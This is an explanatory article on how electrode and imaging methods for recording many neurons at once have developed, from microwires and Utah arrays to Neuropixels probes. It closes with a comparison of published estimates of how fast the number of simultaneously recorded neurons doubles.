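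Monkeys' larger brains had room for many more wires. Nicolelis, Dimitrov and colleagues (2003), in *Chronic, multisite, multielectrode recordings in macaque monkeys*, implanted between 96 and 704 wires in each of three monkeys, in up to five areas of the cortex. They recorded as many as 247 neurons in one session. Eighteen months after the operation, they could still isolate at least 58 neurons in one of the monkeys. If the 247 neurons came from the monkey with 704 wires, that is only about one neuron for every three wires, though researchers often implant more wires than they can record from at once.

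A later project from the same group shows how large that gap can be. In *Chronic, Wireless Recordings of Large Scale Brain Activity*, Schwarz, Lebedev and colleagues (2014) implanted 1,792 wires in one monkey. Their equipment could record only 512 channels at a time, so they recorded 512 channels on each of four consecutive days and isolated 1,874 units in total. The abstract gives this as up to 1,800 units per animal, but the simultaneous count was much smaller. In another monkey, they isolated 494 units from 512 channels in a single wireless recording, or almost one per channel. Stable implants averaged between 0.5 and 1 unit per wire over time.

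Schwarz and colleagues also changed how the wires entered the brain. If a surgeon pushes in many wires together, the tips can press the brain's surface down instead of piercing it. The team instead fixed a grid of guide tubes in place, lightly touching the surface of the cortex. Several days later, they began turning small screws that gradually advanced bundles of 3 to 10 wires over several more days. The wires in each bundle had different lengths, so their tips recorded at different depths. When they wrote their paper, two monkeys with these movable wires had provided recordings for close to five years.

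*Comprehensive Analysis of Tissue Preservation and Recording Quality from Chronic Multielectrode Implants* found that tungsten wires in rats' motor cortex still gave usable recordings after up to six months, the length of the study, with limited loss of neurons. But the brain reacts to any implant. According to *Methods for Neural Ensemble Recordings*, scar tissue often forms a sheath around an electrode within six weeks. Mitrasinovic and colleagues write that neurons near the implant may die and that the device deteriorates, so recordings tend to last months or at most a few years.

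Every wire also needs a contact outside the skull. Schwarz and colleagues used connectors with 36 pins each, so 1,792 wires would need at least 50 connectors. In earlier animals they had cemented the connectors between the blocks of electrodes, but for this monkey they had to build a special module on its head to hold them all.

### The Utah array

Researchers had been placing flat grids of electrodes under cultured neurons since about 1980, and later did the same with pieces of retina. The retina is thin enough for a flat grid to reach its output cells, and Meshulam and Bialek describe how retinal recordings grew from a handful of cells to hundreds. Most of the brain is too thick for this, so in the early 1990s engineers made an array with needles that reach into the cortex.

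The Utah array is a block of silicon with 100 needles, usually about 1.5 millimetres long and 250 to 400 micrometres apart. *Neural Interfaces for Intracortical Recording* describes how manufacturers saw and etch the needles out of a thick piece of silicon, insulate them from one another with glass, and coat the tips with platinum or iridium oxide. Each needle has one recording site, at its tip. Making all the needles together removes much of the hand assembly that microwires require, but manufacturers can vary only some features of the design, such as the spacing.

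Neighbouring needles are too far apart to pick up the same cell clearly, so researchers cannot compare spike heights between needles to tell cells apart. If each tip can isolate neurons within 50 micrometres and the needles are 400 micrometres apart, the tips cover only about 5% of the area beneath the array. Researchers therefore get a sparse sample of a patch of cortex a few millimetres wide, usually at a single depth.

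Each needle yields about as many neurons as a single microwire. In the motor cortex of three monkeys, one group found an average of 119 to 146 neuron-like waveforms on 65 to 85 electrodes, or a little over one for each of the 100 needles. The count included waveforms of varying quality, so the number of well-isolated neurons was probably lower.

Inserting the array can damage the brain. The needles dimple the surface, so surgeons drive them in at high speed with a pneumatic tool. *Neural Interfaces for Intracortical Recording* reports that examinations of the tissue usually reveal tiny haemorrhages and scarring near the tips. The array is also too large for the brains of small animals, so researchers mostly use it in cats, monkeys and people.

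Unlike the other devices here, the Utah array has been used in people. *Interim safety profile from the feasibility study* (2023) describes the BrainGate trials, in which surgeons implant one or two arrays in the motor cortex of people with paralysis so that they can control computers by attempting or imagining movements. The first results were discouraging for permanent use. *Mechanical and Biological Interactions of Implants with the Brain* reports that the first participant's recordings failed after 6.5 months because of a short circuit in the electrodes, cable or connector, and that the second participant's signals disappeared abruptly after ten months for unexplained technical reasons.

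Later implants lasted much longer. *Neural control of cursor trajectory and click by a human with tetraplegia* (2011) describes a participant who could still control a computer cursor 1,000 days after the operation. The best evidence comes from Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025), who analysed 20 arrays in *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*. They found spikes on an average of 35.6% of the electrodes, and this share declined by only 7% over periods of up to 7.6 years. At that average, an array with 96 connected needles has about 34 working electrodes, but it can still remain useful for years.

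Arrays can stay in place for longer still. In *Long-term safety and efficacy of intracortical microstimulation in humans*, five people with spinal cord injuries had them for 2 to 10 years, though the researchers were using them to deliver current that produced sensations of touch. In *Material damage to multielectrode arrays after electrolytic lesioning is insignificant*, Tor, Clarke and colleagues (2026) examined eight arrays that had spent 594 to 2,680 days in four monkeys. But how long arrays work varies greatly between monkeys, according to *Chronic stability of a neuroprosthesis comprising multiple adjacent Utah arrays in monkeys*.

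Researchers have raised the number of channels mainly by implanting more arrays. In one study, each monkey had 16 arrays of 64 needles, or 1,024 channels. But each array needs its own space on the cortex and its own bundle of wires, so the surgeon has to fit the arrays side by side and route all the bundles to a connector on the skull.

### One wire for every site

Luan and colleagues summarise the conventional design as one wire for one sensor. The recording sites take up very little space, and most of the volume an implant displaces is mechanical support and wiring. Each microwire or Utah needle adds a shaft 20 to 100 micrometres wide and a few millimetres long, with a single site at the end. Doubling the number of sites means pushing twice as many shafts into the brain, which does more damage to the cells the experiment is meant to record.

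The yield per wire did not rise enough to compensate. Schwarz and colleagues estimate that restoring limb movements with a prosthesis might require recording 5,000 to 10,000 neurons at once. At their yield of 0.5 to 1 unit per wire, recording 10,000 neurons would take 10,000 to 20,000 wires and at least 278 of their 36-pin connectors.

Engineers later removed the connectors by bundling microwires and bonding their ends directly to an amplifier chip adapted from an infrared camera sensor. Luan and colleagues report that a larger version had 65,536 available channels. In a sheep, more than 30,000 of these channels picked up the slow, summed activity of many cells, not the activity of individual neurons. In a rat, researchers isolated 700 units from 1,300 channels, or about 0.5 per channel, which is no better than ordinary microwires. The chip made it much easier to get the signals out, but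 each recording site still needed its own wire.

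## Silicon probes and Neuropixels

Engineers got around the need for one wire per recording site by borrowing methods from chip factories. Chip makers print circuits onto thin discs of silicon, called wafers, and printing fifty metal tracks takes little more work than printing one. A needle made from a wafer can carry many recording sites along its length, as well as electronics. Neuropixels probes, which appeared in 2017, have 960 sites on a shank about as wide as a hair. Most later versions added sites, stability or new functions but still read only 384 channels at a time, so they did not always record more neurons at once.

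### Printing electrodes onto silicon

Kensall Wise made some of the earliest silicon probes as a graduate student at Stanford. In *An Integrated-Circuit Approach to Extracellular Microelectrodes* (1970), Wise, Angell and Starr coated a wafer with a light-sensitive lacquer, shone light on it through a patterned mask, and washed part of the lacquer away so that they could etch or plate only the uncovered areas. They repeated these steps to lay down strips of gold, cover them with 0.4 micrometres of glass, and open a small hole in the glass at the tip of each strip to make a recording site.

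At the time, most people considered electrode-making an art. When two conventional electrodes were used side by side, the distance between their tips often changed as they went into the brain. Wise and colleagues made their electrodes on silicon, where a mask fixed that distance, which could be as small as 10 micrometres. Once they had a mask, making a probe with a dozen electrodes took the same steps as making a probe with one. A production run took one person one to two weeks and yielded roughly 40 to 90 probes. The probes picked up spikes from single neurons in the cortex of cats, and the team already proposed building amplifiers onto the silicon.

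The hard part was etching away most of the wafer's thickness to leave a slender needle without etching all the way through. According to the University of Michigan's *The Michigan Probe* (2016), Wise dropped the work for lack of reliable funding and resumed it at Michigan in 1981. By then other researchers had discovered that silicon containing a lot of boron barely dissolves during etching. Wise's team could let boron soak into the wafer in the shape of a probe and then etch until only the probe was left.

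This made the probes reliable enough to hand out to other laboratories. Over about 25 years the team made nearly 10,000 of them in more than 100 designs, and in 2004 some of its members founded a company, NeuroNexus, to sell them. In the early 1990s György Buzsáki's laboratory used a Michigan probe with six shanks and 24 sites to study 50 neurons in the hippocampus of a rat. That was fewer than Wilson and McNaughton recorded with tetrodes at about the same time, but Buzsáki valued being able to sample many points within a very small volume of tissue.

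Closely spaced sites also help with spike sorting. Seymour, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *State-of-the-art MEMS and microsystem tools for brain research*, describe a test with 54 sites on one shank. The researchers sorted spikes using groups of four neighbouring sites, which imitate a tetrode, and then larger groups. The larger groups separated the neurons better, even though the sites were fairly far apart (43 to 65 micrometres).

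As engineers added recording sites, they ran out of room for the metal tracks that connect the sites to the outside. In a 2018 review, Steinmetz and colleagues call the number of tracks that fit along the shank the critical constraint on such probes. Engineers could fit up to 200 sites on a thin shank by drawing the tracks with an electron beam, which makes finer lines than light does. But every track still needed its own connection to an amplifier outside the probe, and the cables became too bulky for a small animal to carry. Amplifiers were also expensive. Buzsáki puts the cost of an early system with 128 sites, 128 amplifiers and 128 wires at more than $250,000.

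Multiplexing reduces the number of wires by sending several signals along the same one in turn. Khalil Najafi, one of Wise's early doctoral students, built a probe with its own electronics on which ten sites shared a wire. In 2011, *Multiplexed, High Density Electrophysiology with Nanofabricated Neural Probes* described finely wired probes connected to a custom chip that amplified and multiplexed 64 channels. These devices had the main elements of Neuropixels, but on a much smaller scale.

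### Amplifiers, digitisers and switches on the probe

*Fully Integrated Silicon Probes for High-Density Recording of Neural Activity* (Jun, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first Neuropixels probe. The shank, which goes into the brain, is 10 millimetres long, 70 micrometres wide and 20 micrometres thick. The base, which stays outside and holds the electronics, measures 6 by 9 millimetres. Several research charities and institutes funded the probe, and imec, a Belgian microelectronics research centre, makes the shank and base as a single chip, using much the same process as for computer chips.

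A switch under each site connects it to one of the metal lines that run up the shank, or leaves it disconnected. At the base, each selected line has its own amplifier and filters. A digitiser then converts the voltage on each amplified channel to a number, one channel at a time. Further circuits merge these numbers into one stream, which leaves through a single thin cable. Because the cable carries numbers rather than faint voltages, its movements do not add noise to the recording.

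The probe samples each of its 384 channels 30,000 times a second and stores each sample in 10 bits:

384 × 30,000 × 10 = 115.2 million bits per second

Ten bits can distinguish 1,024 voltage levels. That is too few to cover the brain's large slow waves and still resolve small spikes, so the probe records the slow signals separately, at 2,500 samples a second. This adds 9.6 megabits per second, for a total of about 125. Reading all 960 sites this way would require about 312 megabits per second.

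The metal lines are a tighter limit than the data rate. Multiplexing at the base reduces the number of wires that leave the probe, but every channel still needs its own line along the shank. A 2019 article in IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine calls this the wiring bottleneck and the probe's main drawback.

The switches let experimenters choose which sites to connect to the 384 lines. At the densest setting, the selected sites cover about 3.8 millimetres of the shank. Using half of the sites in each stretch doubles this to about 7.7 millimetres, enough to reach from the top of a mouse's cortex to structures deep in its brain. Experimenters can also cover more places by recording from one part of the shank and then switching to another, but the probe still records from only 384 sites at once.

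Jun and colleagues also tried putting a small amplifier directly under each site, where the signal is strongest. These versions showed no advantage in the brain and were noisier and more sensitive to light. Jun and colleagues preferred the design with all the amplifiers in the base.

Neuropixels probes displace much less brain tissue per recording channel than wires do. The dimensions in a 2018 review by Steinmetz and colleagues imply that a bundle of ordinary microwires inserted 1.5 millimetres deep displaces about 2.95 million cubic micrometres per channel. A tetrode displaces 471,000 and a Neuropixels probe 14,000, about 200 times less than the microwires. Steinmetz and colleagues also expected chip-style mass production to lower the price to about €1,000 per probe, with no separate amplifiers to buy.

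### What the first version recorded

In their best-known experiment, Jun and colleagues inserted two probes into the brain of an awake mouse with its head held still. One passed through sensory cortex, hippocampus and thalamus, and the other through motor cortex and striatum. Together they recorded 741 neurons at once. If each probe used all 384 of its channels, that is 0.96 neurons per site in use.

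Across 15 recordings from 13 mice, Jun and colleagues isolated an average of 0.64 neurons per site, with large differences between brain structures. At that rate, two probes would record about 490 neurons, so the count of 741 was about 50% above average. Another single-probe recording gave 206 neurons, or 0.54 per channel.

The yield is below one neuron per site because the same neuron appears on several sites. On average, each site picked up signals above 20 microvolts from 6.9 of the isolated neurons, and each neuron appeared on 9.5 sites. Dividing 6.9 by 9.5 gives about 0.7 distinct neurons per site, close to the measured average. The overlap is deliberate, because a sorter can separate neurons well when each appears on at least four to six sites. Spreading the same 384 sites farther apart would cover more neurons but make them harder to distinguish.

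Earlier silicon probes typically recorded a few dozen neurons per shank. One system recorded more than 300 neurons, but it needed 16 shanks and external equipment too large for a freely moving rodent. The Neuropixels probe was light enough for rats and mice to carry. Jun and colleagues recorded 127 neurons from one rat 49 days after implanting a probe, and more than 100 neurons from a mouse for over 150 days.

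### More sites with the same number of channels

*Neuropixels 2.0* (Steinmetz, Aydin and colleagues, 2021) describes a probe with 1,280 sites per shank, up from 960, and a four-shank version with 5,120 sites. Each probe still has 384 channels. The four shanks can cover a flat patch of tissue about 0.7 millimetres on a side, which suits layered structures such as the cortex. With two probes in one freely moving mouse, the team recorded from 6,144 sites, 768 at a time over eight rounds.

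The new probe is also about a third the size. Two of them and the circuit board they plug into weigh about 1.1 grams, and a mouse can carry about 3 grams without much trouble. Each sample now has 14 bits, enough to record spikes and slow waves in the same stream. The data rate rises to 161 megabits per second, though the number of channels stays the same.

Most of the scientific gain in version 2.0 was in stability. Its sites form straight columns with only 15 micrometres between rows, which makes drift along the shank easier to measure and correct. The team tested the correction by moving a probe up and down by 50 micrometres during three recordings. Correction raised the number of neurons whose firing rates did not vary with the movement from 156 to 181 in the first recording, from 103 to 201 in the second and from 22 to 108 in the third. Most of the additional neurons were already in the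 uncorrected recordings, but their spikes had been detected only intermittently as the probe moved.

The team also followed neurons from one day to the next. They showed mice 112 natural images and used each neuron's pattern of responses as a fingerprint. They estimated that their software correctly matched 93% of the well-isolated neurons across sessions up to 16 days apart, and 85% across sessions three to nine weeks apart. In one of the three mice, however, they lost almost all the tracked neurons at once, perhaps because the probe had moved sideways. Such tracking matters for studying learning, but it doesn't increase the number of neurons recorded simultaneously.

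The single-shank version 2.0 probe can record from more sites than it has channels by connecting two distant sites to the same channel. Software then works out which of the two each spike came from. When every channel is shared, the probe records from 768 sites through 384 channels. Each shared channel carries the average of its two sites, which halves the height of every spike but reduces the noise by less. In four tests, the combined recordings gave 75, 44, 20 and 29 neurons, while recording the two sets of sites one after the other had given totals of 215, 139, 40 and 237. Doubling the sites therefore produced fewer neurons than one set alone would typically give, although they came from twice the length of brain.

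Monkeys' brains require a longer shank, and *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* introduces a 45-millimetre probe with 4,416 sites, of which the experimenter again selects 384. Its developers report recording more than 3,000 neurons in a single session. One probe could not record nearly that many at once, so that total requires several probes or several selections of sites. The improvement is in reach, because a single insertion now reaches deep areas that Utah arrays cannot.

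The Ultra version packs its sites much closer together over a shorter stretch of tissue. The University of Washington's *Probe powerfully records neural circuits during behavior* explains that this version distinguishes types of brain cell more accurately and detects cells whose signals cover only a very small area. On an ordinary probe, such a signal can fall between two sites. Denser sites can therefore record neurons that other probes miss, but with a fixed number of channels they cover a smaller region.

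*Neuropixels Opto* (Anna Lakunina and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype probe that helps identify cells in a different way, by using light. It has 960 recording sites and 28 light emitters, half of them blue and half red. Researchers genetically modify a mouse so that one type of neuron fires in response to light. They then flash an emitter, and units that fire almost immediately probably belong to that type. The emitters help identify a unit's type but do not increase the number of units recorded.

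### Neuropixels in people

Thousands of laboratories have used Neuropixels, mostly in rodents but also in monkeys and people, according to *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026). The human recordings take place during brain surgery that the patient needs anyway. In *Large-scale neural recordings with single neuron resolution using Neuropixels probes in human cortex*, Angelique Paulk and colleagues (2022) used a variant with a thicker shank and recorded more than 200 well-isolated units at once. Earlier methods had usually recorded a few neurons per electrode.

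Some reported neuron counts for people are pooled across recording sites. Matthew Leonard and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, recorded 685 neurons from nine sites in the cortex, an average of about 76 per site, while participants listened to sentences.

A stiff shank is a poor choice for a permanent implant in a large brain, which moves more than a mouse's. Steinmetz and colleagues argued in a 2018 review that long-term implants in large animals need probes that bend or float with the tissue. The company Neuralink uses flexible polymer threads for this reason. Its 2019 version for rats had 3,072 electrodes, and the implant that a person first received in January 2024 has 1,024. The number of neurons recorded can differ from the number of electrodes.

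### Several probes in one brain

The simplest way to exceed 384 channels is to insert more probes. Each Neuropixels probe needs only one data cable, so several can fit close together. By 2018, researchers had placed eight in the brain of a head-fixed mouse and recorded from more than 3,000 sites at once. In their review, Steinmetz and colleagues call this roughly ten times the scale of any previous technology.

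Using several probes increases the number of units recorded at once. At the Allen Institute's average of about 225 units per probe after quality checks, six probes would give about 1,350. But every probe needs its own path into the brain and a device to hold it in place, and the paths must not cross.

Freely moving animals can carry fewer probes. Luo, Bondy and colleagues (2020), in *An approach for long-term, multi-probe Neuropixels recordings in unrestrained rats*, implanted several probes per rat and recorded hundreds of units for months. The yield depended strongly on where in the brain the recording sites were. They also reused the probes after removing them, with only a small increase in noise. Cheng, DeWeese and colleagues (2026), in *SCREWx*, point out that the fixtures are often the limiting factor, because heavy ones restrict how many probes a small animal can carry and bulky ones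 keep the probes from reaching neighbouring regions. They designed a lighter fixture to ease both problems.

### Reading more than a thousand channels from one probe

Engineers at imec also built a probe to reduce the wiring bottleneck. Its recording sites share lines inside the shank, so it can read all 1,356 sites at once (Raducanu, Yazicioglu and colleagues, 2017, *Time Multiplexed Active Neural Probe with 1356 Parallel Recording Sites*).

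Eight sites share each line. The probe samples each site 40,000 times a second, so the line switches 320,000 times a second and each site gets a turn of about 3 microseconds. To respond that quickly, each site needs an amplifier directly beneath it, but the amplifier also lets in high-frequency noise. Sampling then mixes this noise into the frequencies where spikes occur. Filters would normally remove the noise before sampling, but they do not fit under a site 20 micrometres wide. Raducanu and colleagues instead sum the signal over 2.5 microseconds of each turn, which averages out some of the noise.

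Heat is another constraint. The team wanted the probe to warm the brain by no more than 1°C, and their simulations showed that this limited the shank to 4.5 milliwatts. Dividing that among more than a thousand amplifiers leaves each with very little power, and amplifiers with less power are noisier.

The probe has a noise level of 12.4 microvolts when half of its sites are in use. In their 2018 review, Steinmetz and colleagues put the noise at 31 microvolts when all the sites are in use, compared with 5.5 for Neuropixels. Raducanu and colleagues consider the full-probe signal good enough for typical experiments, but many neurons produce spikes of only 50 to 100 microvolts, which would be much harder to sort with that much noise. The shank also has about 3.6 times the cross-section of a Neuropixels shank. Having 3.5 times as many channels would therefore not necessarily let the probe record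 3.5 times as many neurons.

Neuropixels' own developers increased the number of channels without making sites share lines. Each shank of a four-shank 2.0 probe has enough lines to read 384 sites, but the base has electronics for only 384 channels in total. The Quad Base probe that Chang and colleagues introduced in July 2026 has the same four shanks and 5,120 sites but 1,536 channels. Its base is 10.2 millimetres wide instead of 3.5, and its noise is similar to the 2.0 probe's.

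With two of these probes, Chang and colleagues recorded from 3,072 channels at once in head-fixed mice. Over 40 sessions in six mice, they recorded an average of 1,139 units that Kilosort4 rated as good. When they discarded data to imitate the channel selections of standard 2.0 probes, the average fell to about 285. The fourfold difference is unsurprising because both figures come from the same recordings and the smaller one uses a quarter of the channels. A better test would compare the two kinds of probe in separate experiments. Still, the larger probe can cover several regions densely in a single session. On average, five brain areas yielded at least 20 units each, compared with two in the imitation.

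A larger base is a drawback for animals that have to carry it. Yang, Aymerich and colleagues shrank the electronics instead. In *A Highly-Integrated 1536-Channel Quad-Shank Monolithic Neural Probe in 55nm CMOS*, they used a newer chip process to fit 1,536 channels into the base area that had previously held 384, and each channel uses less than a quarter of the power. The base has 96 digitisers, each shared in turn by 16 channels. At 30,000 samples a second and 12 bits per sample, the probe sends out 553 megabits per second, almost five times the spike data of version 1.0. The team tested it in salt water by playing in a previously recorded brain signal, so they had no neuron count.

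The table compares channels with neurons for several recordings, each made in one animal at one time.

| Recording | Channels | Neurons or units | Per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tetrodes, rat hippocampus, 1993 (best rat) | 48 | 148 | 3.1 |
| Microwires, monkey cortex, 2014 | 512 | 494 | 0.96 |
| Two Neuropixels 1.0 probes, mouse, 2017 (best reported) | 768 | 741 | 0.96 |
| Two Quad Base probes, mouse, 2026 (average) | 3,072 | 1,139 | 0.37 |

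The number of channels grew 64-fold between the first row and the last, while the number of neurons grew less than eightfold. Part of the difference comes from the choice of recordings. Wilson and McNaughton worked in the hippocampus, where cells are packed tightly, and the four rows use different standards for what counts as a neuron. Dense probes also use many channels to record the same cell. In the Quad Base experiments, some channels may have been outside the brain, because Chang and colleagues aimed some insertions at targets only 1.3 millimetres deep, and 384 neighbouring sites on one shank cover about 2.9 millimetres.

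Comparing the Quad Base average with the best recording of 2017 also understates the progress. At the average yield of the first Neuropixels experiments, two probes would have recorded about 490 neurons. The Quad Base average is 2.3 times that, with four times as many channels.

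## How the doubling time was measured, and how it changed

Two recordings are not enough to tell how fast the number of neurons recorded at once has grown. Researchers could record two neurons in the late 1970s, and Wilson and McNaughton recorded 148 in one rat in 1993, so the number doubled about every 2.3 years. Jun and colleagues recorded 741 in 2017, so from 1993 to 2017 it doubled only about every 10 years.

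In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording fitted a single curve to dozens of recordings from five decades and found a doubling time of 7.4 years. Later estimates range from 3.6 to 6 years. They are based on much of the same data, so a good part of the disagreement comes from the choice of years and type of curve.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at N0 and doubles every T years, then after t years it has reached

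N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

If the doubling time, T, is 7.4 years, the number of neurons recorded at once rises from 10 to 20 in 7.4 years, to 40 in 14.8 and to 80 in 22.2. It grows about 10% a year, or tenfold in roughly 25 years.

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula into a straight line:

log2 N(t) = log2 N0 + t/T

The line rises by one for every doubling, so its slope is 1/T. Researchers therefore plot neuron counts on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 2 neurons is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Growth with a constant doubling time forms a straight line on this scale, which bends upward if the doubling time gets shorter. To estimate the doubling time, a researcher plots the base-2 logarithm of each study's count against its year, finds the straight line that passes closest to the points, and divides one by its slope.

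### The 2011 survey

Stevenson and Kording published their estimate in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, a paper mainly about what larger recordings mean for statistical methods. According to Musacchio's *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, the pair examined 56 studies, from the single electrodes of the 1950s to the arrays of their own time. Their fit gave a doubling time of 7.4 ± 0.4 years.

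Stevenson and Kording wanted to know the largest number of neurons that anyone could record in each period. The 56 studies they used span five decades, or about one a year. A later survey credits them with a rule that drops any paper reporting fewer neurons than ten earlier papers. The rule keeps studies at or near the record and excludes nearly all ordinary experiments.

Stevenson and Kording compared their result to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, points out that computer speed has grown much faster than neuron counts, and that the cost of reading DNA has fallen faster still. In 15 years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 180-fold, while one that doubles every 7.4 years grows about fourfold.

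Kording was impatient with this pace. "We'll all be dead before we can record even part of a mouse brain," he said in a news article posted by Caltech. The article describes a meeting about how to break "Stevenson's law". DARPA, the US military's research agency, was offering $60 million for technology that could record a million neurons at once within four years. Reaching a million from 500 would have required the number to double about every four and a half months. The largest counts with electrodes are still in the thousands.

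### The forecast for 2026

Stevenson and Kording also made a prediction. If the trend continued, they wrote, researchers should be able to record about 1,000 neurons at once within 15 years, which means by 2026. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013) puts the capacity of electrode arrays at about 250 neurons. Taking that as the figure for 2011,

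250 × 2^(15/7.4) ≈ 1,020

Allowing for the stated uncertainty of 0.4 years changes the answer only to between about 950 and 1,100.

The figure of 250 neurons is for good equipment, and the record was higher. Nicolelis and colleagues had already recorded 247 neurons from a monkey in 2003, when the curve with a 7.4-year doubling time was at about 120. A line fitted to near-record studies runs through the middle of them, so some recordings should always lie well above it.

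Chang and colleagues recorded an average of 1,139 units with two Quad Base probes in 2026, very close to the forecast of 1,020. Musacchio concludes that the forecast largely held and that recordings of hundreds to thousands of neurons are now routine.

The largest recordings have gone further. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, write that electrode recordings grew from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand. If the growth was from 300 to 3,000 neurons, the doubling time from 2008 to 2025 was about 5.1 years. The forecast was about right for what a well-equipped laboratory can now record, but too low for the largest recordings.

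### Why later estimates are shorter

Stevenson kept adding recordings to his list and later shortened his estimate of the doubling time to about 6 years. The introduction to the list on the Stevenson Lab website still gives about 7, and many papers also repeat the older number. *From calcium imaging to graph topology*, a 2022 review, for example, gives a doubling time of seven years since 1960. These repetitions come from the same survey, so they make the figure look better supported than it is.

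In 2021, Anne Urai, Brent Doiron and two colleagues extended the data in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*. They continued the original line to the present and plotted newer recordings beside it. They judged that the prediction had held, but did not fit a new line to the electrode data.

Patrick Mineault, a neuroscientist, estimated the doubling time the same year on his blog, xcorr. He used Urai's electrode data but replaced the usual straight-line fit with a Poisson regression, a method designed for counts, and got a doubling time of 4.5 years.

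The difference comes from how each method weights the studies. An ordinary fit on a logarithmic scale treats equal percentage errors alike, so predicting 2 neurons for a study that recorded 1 is as bad as predicting 2,000 for a study that recorded 1,000. A Poisson model assumes that counts scatter by about the square root of their expected value. A study expected to record 4 neurons would typically be off by about 2, or 50%, but one expected to record 10,000 would be off by only about 100, or 1%. The curve therefore has to pass very close to the largest counts but can miss the small ones by a larger percentage. Because the largest counts are recent, the fit mostly reflects recent growth, and Mineault notes that this shortens the estimated doubling time if growth has been speeding up.

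Mineault saw that his line fitted the early decades badly. The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini had asked why progress should follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale, since some technologies have improved at an increasing rate. Mineault then fitted a double exponential, a curve on which the growth rate rises over time. It fitted the data much better and gave a doubling time of 3.6 years for 2021, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 3.7. If growth continues along this curve, recordings will average a million neurons by 2045.

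That interval is much too narrow, because neuron counts vary far more than a Poisson model predicts. Wilson and McNaughton's counts from three rats with the same kind of implant averaged 101 neurons. A Poisson model would predict a standard deviation of about 10, but the actual value is 41. Counts from different laboratories, with different animals and equipment, should vary even more.

Stevenson replied by repeating the analysis with slightly different models and, according to xcorr, got doubling times between 4.5 and 5.6 years, depending on the assumptions. That range is probably a better guide to the uncertainty than any of the published error margins. The estimates of 7.4 ± 0.4 and 3.6 ± 0.1 years cannot both be right for the same quantity. Each margin covers only the scatter around one chosen curve, not the uncertainty about which curve to use.

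The largest survey so far is in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) of how neuroscience might help make AI systems safe. They collected all 44,000 neuroscience abstracts on the preprint server bioRxiv up to September 2024 and used a language model, GPT-4o, to pick out 513 papers that seemed likely to report large recordings. They then used the model to extract the number of neurons recorded at once from the full papers, and Mineault checked the results by hand. After they merged these papers with the earlier lists, removed duplicates and applied the rule about ten earlier papers, 151 papers remained.

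An ordinary straight-line fit to the logarithm of the counts, using only recordings made after 1990, gave a doubling time of 5.2 ± 0.2 years for electrodes. The many large recordings of the past decade and the omission of the early decades probably explain part of the difference from 7.4 years.

None of these estimates is fully independent of the others. Urai credits Stevenson's list as the basis of her data in her public code repository, *largescale_recordings* (2021). Mineault used her data for his blog post, and the 2024 survey used both lists. An error in Stevenson's early entries could therefore have passed into any analysis that covers those years.

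### Calcium imaging

Researchers can also record single neurons without electrodes. In calcium imaging, they film neurons containing a molecule that glows more brightly when the cell is active. One microscope can cover far more cells than a set of probes, and the number of neurons recorded this way has grown much faster than the number recorded with electrodes. Mineault estimated in a 2021 blog post that it doubled in a little under 2 years, and Mineault and colleagues later estimated a doubling time of 1.6 ± 0.2 years.

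The first of these estimates depended on a value that Mineault chose somewhat arbitrarily. The imaging counts were too scattered for the Poisson model to work well, so he switched to one that allows extra variation. He tried to estimate the amount of variation from the data, but the calculation did not converge, so he set it by hand. He warned that new data could change the result wildly.

Zanichelli and colleagues write that the number of neurons imaged at once grew from a few thousand in 2008 to about one million in the mouse cortex. If the starting figure was 3,000, the number doubled about every two years. Borthwick, in *One Million Brain Cells and Counting*, credits Alipasha Vaziri of Rockefeller University with recording more than a million neurons.

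Imaging, however, usually cannot show exactly when each neuron spiked, as an electrode can, because the glow rises and fades much more slowly than a spike. Urai and colleagues add that imaging more neurons means sacrificing speed, signal quality or depth. Zanichelli and colleagues combine the number of neurons with the sampling rate and estimate that the effective amount of data from neural recordings has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every 2.6 years. This is slower than the growth in imaged neurons alone.

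Imaging also cannot record more neurons than an animal has. Researchers already image nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, so the count for that animal cannot double again. Mineault and colleagues expect researchers to focus instead on improving the signal from each neuron as imaging approaches whole brains.

### Extrapolating to a whole mouse brain

A difference of two or three years in the doubling time matters little for next year's recordings but a great deal over decades. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Going from 1,000 neurons to 70 million is a 70,000-fold increase, or about 16.1 doublings. The table shows how long that would take at each rate if the rate stayed constant, and how many neurons each rate would have implied for 2026.

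| Estimate for electrodes | Doubling time (years) | Growth per year | Neurons in 2026, from 250 in 2011 | Years from 1,000 neurons to 70 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 | 10% | 1,020 | 119 |
| Stevenson's update | 6 | 12% | 1,410 | 97 |
| Mineault and colleagues, after 1990 | 5.2 | 14% | 1,850 | 84 |
| xcorr, Poisson fit | 4.5 | 17% | 2,520 | 72 |
| xcorr, accelerating curve, rate in 2021 | 3.6 | 21% | 4,490 | 58 |

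The longest wait in the last column is twice the shortest. Even 58 years may be too long if the accelerating curve is right, because the doubling time would then keep falling after 2021.

Recent recordings do not show which row is right. The large electrode recordings of 2025 and 2026 range from about 1,100 neurons to several thousand, which covers nearly the whole fourth column, so the success of the 2011 forecast is weak evidence for a doubling time of 7.4 years in particular. Fifteen years is only two or three doublings, and the counts vary too much between experiments to distinguish the estimates over such a short period.

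The wait looks far shorter with calcium imaging. Going from one million neurons to 70 million takes about 6.1 doublings, or about ten years at 1.6 years each. Urai and colleagues, who considered both methods, wrote in 2021 that whole-brain recording in mice might be between two decades and a century away. That wide range is reasonable, because the estimate depends so much on the method and the growth rate. The range also assumes that no physical limit will stop the growth, which is doubtful for both methods.

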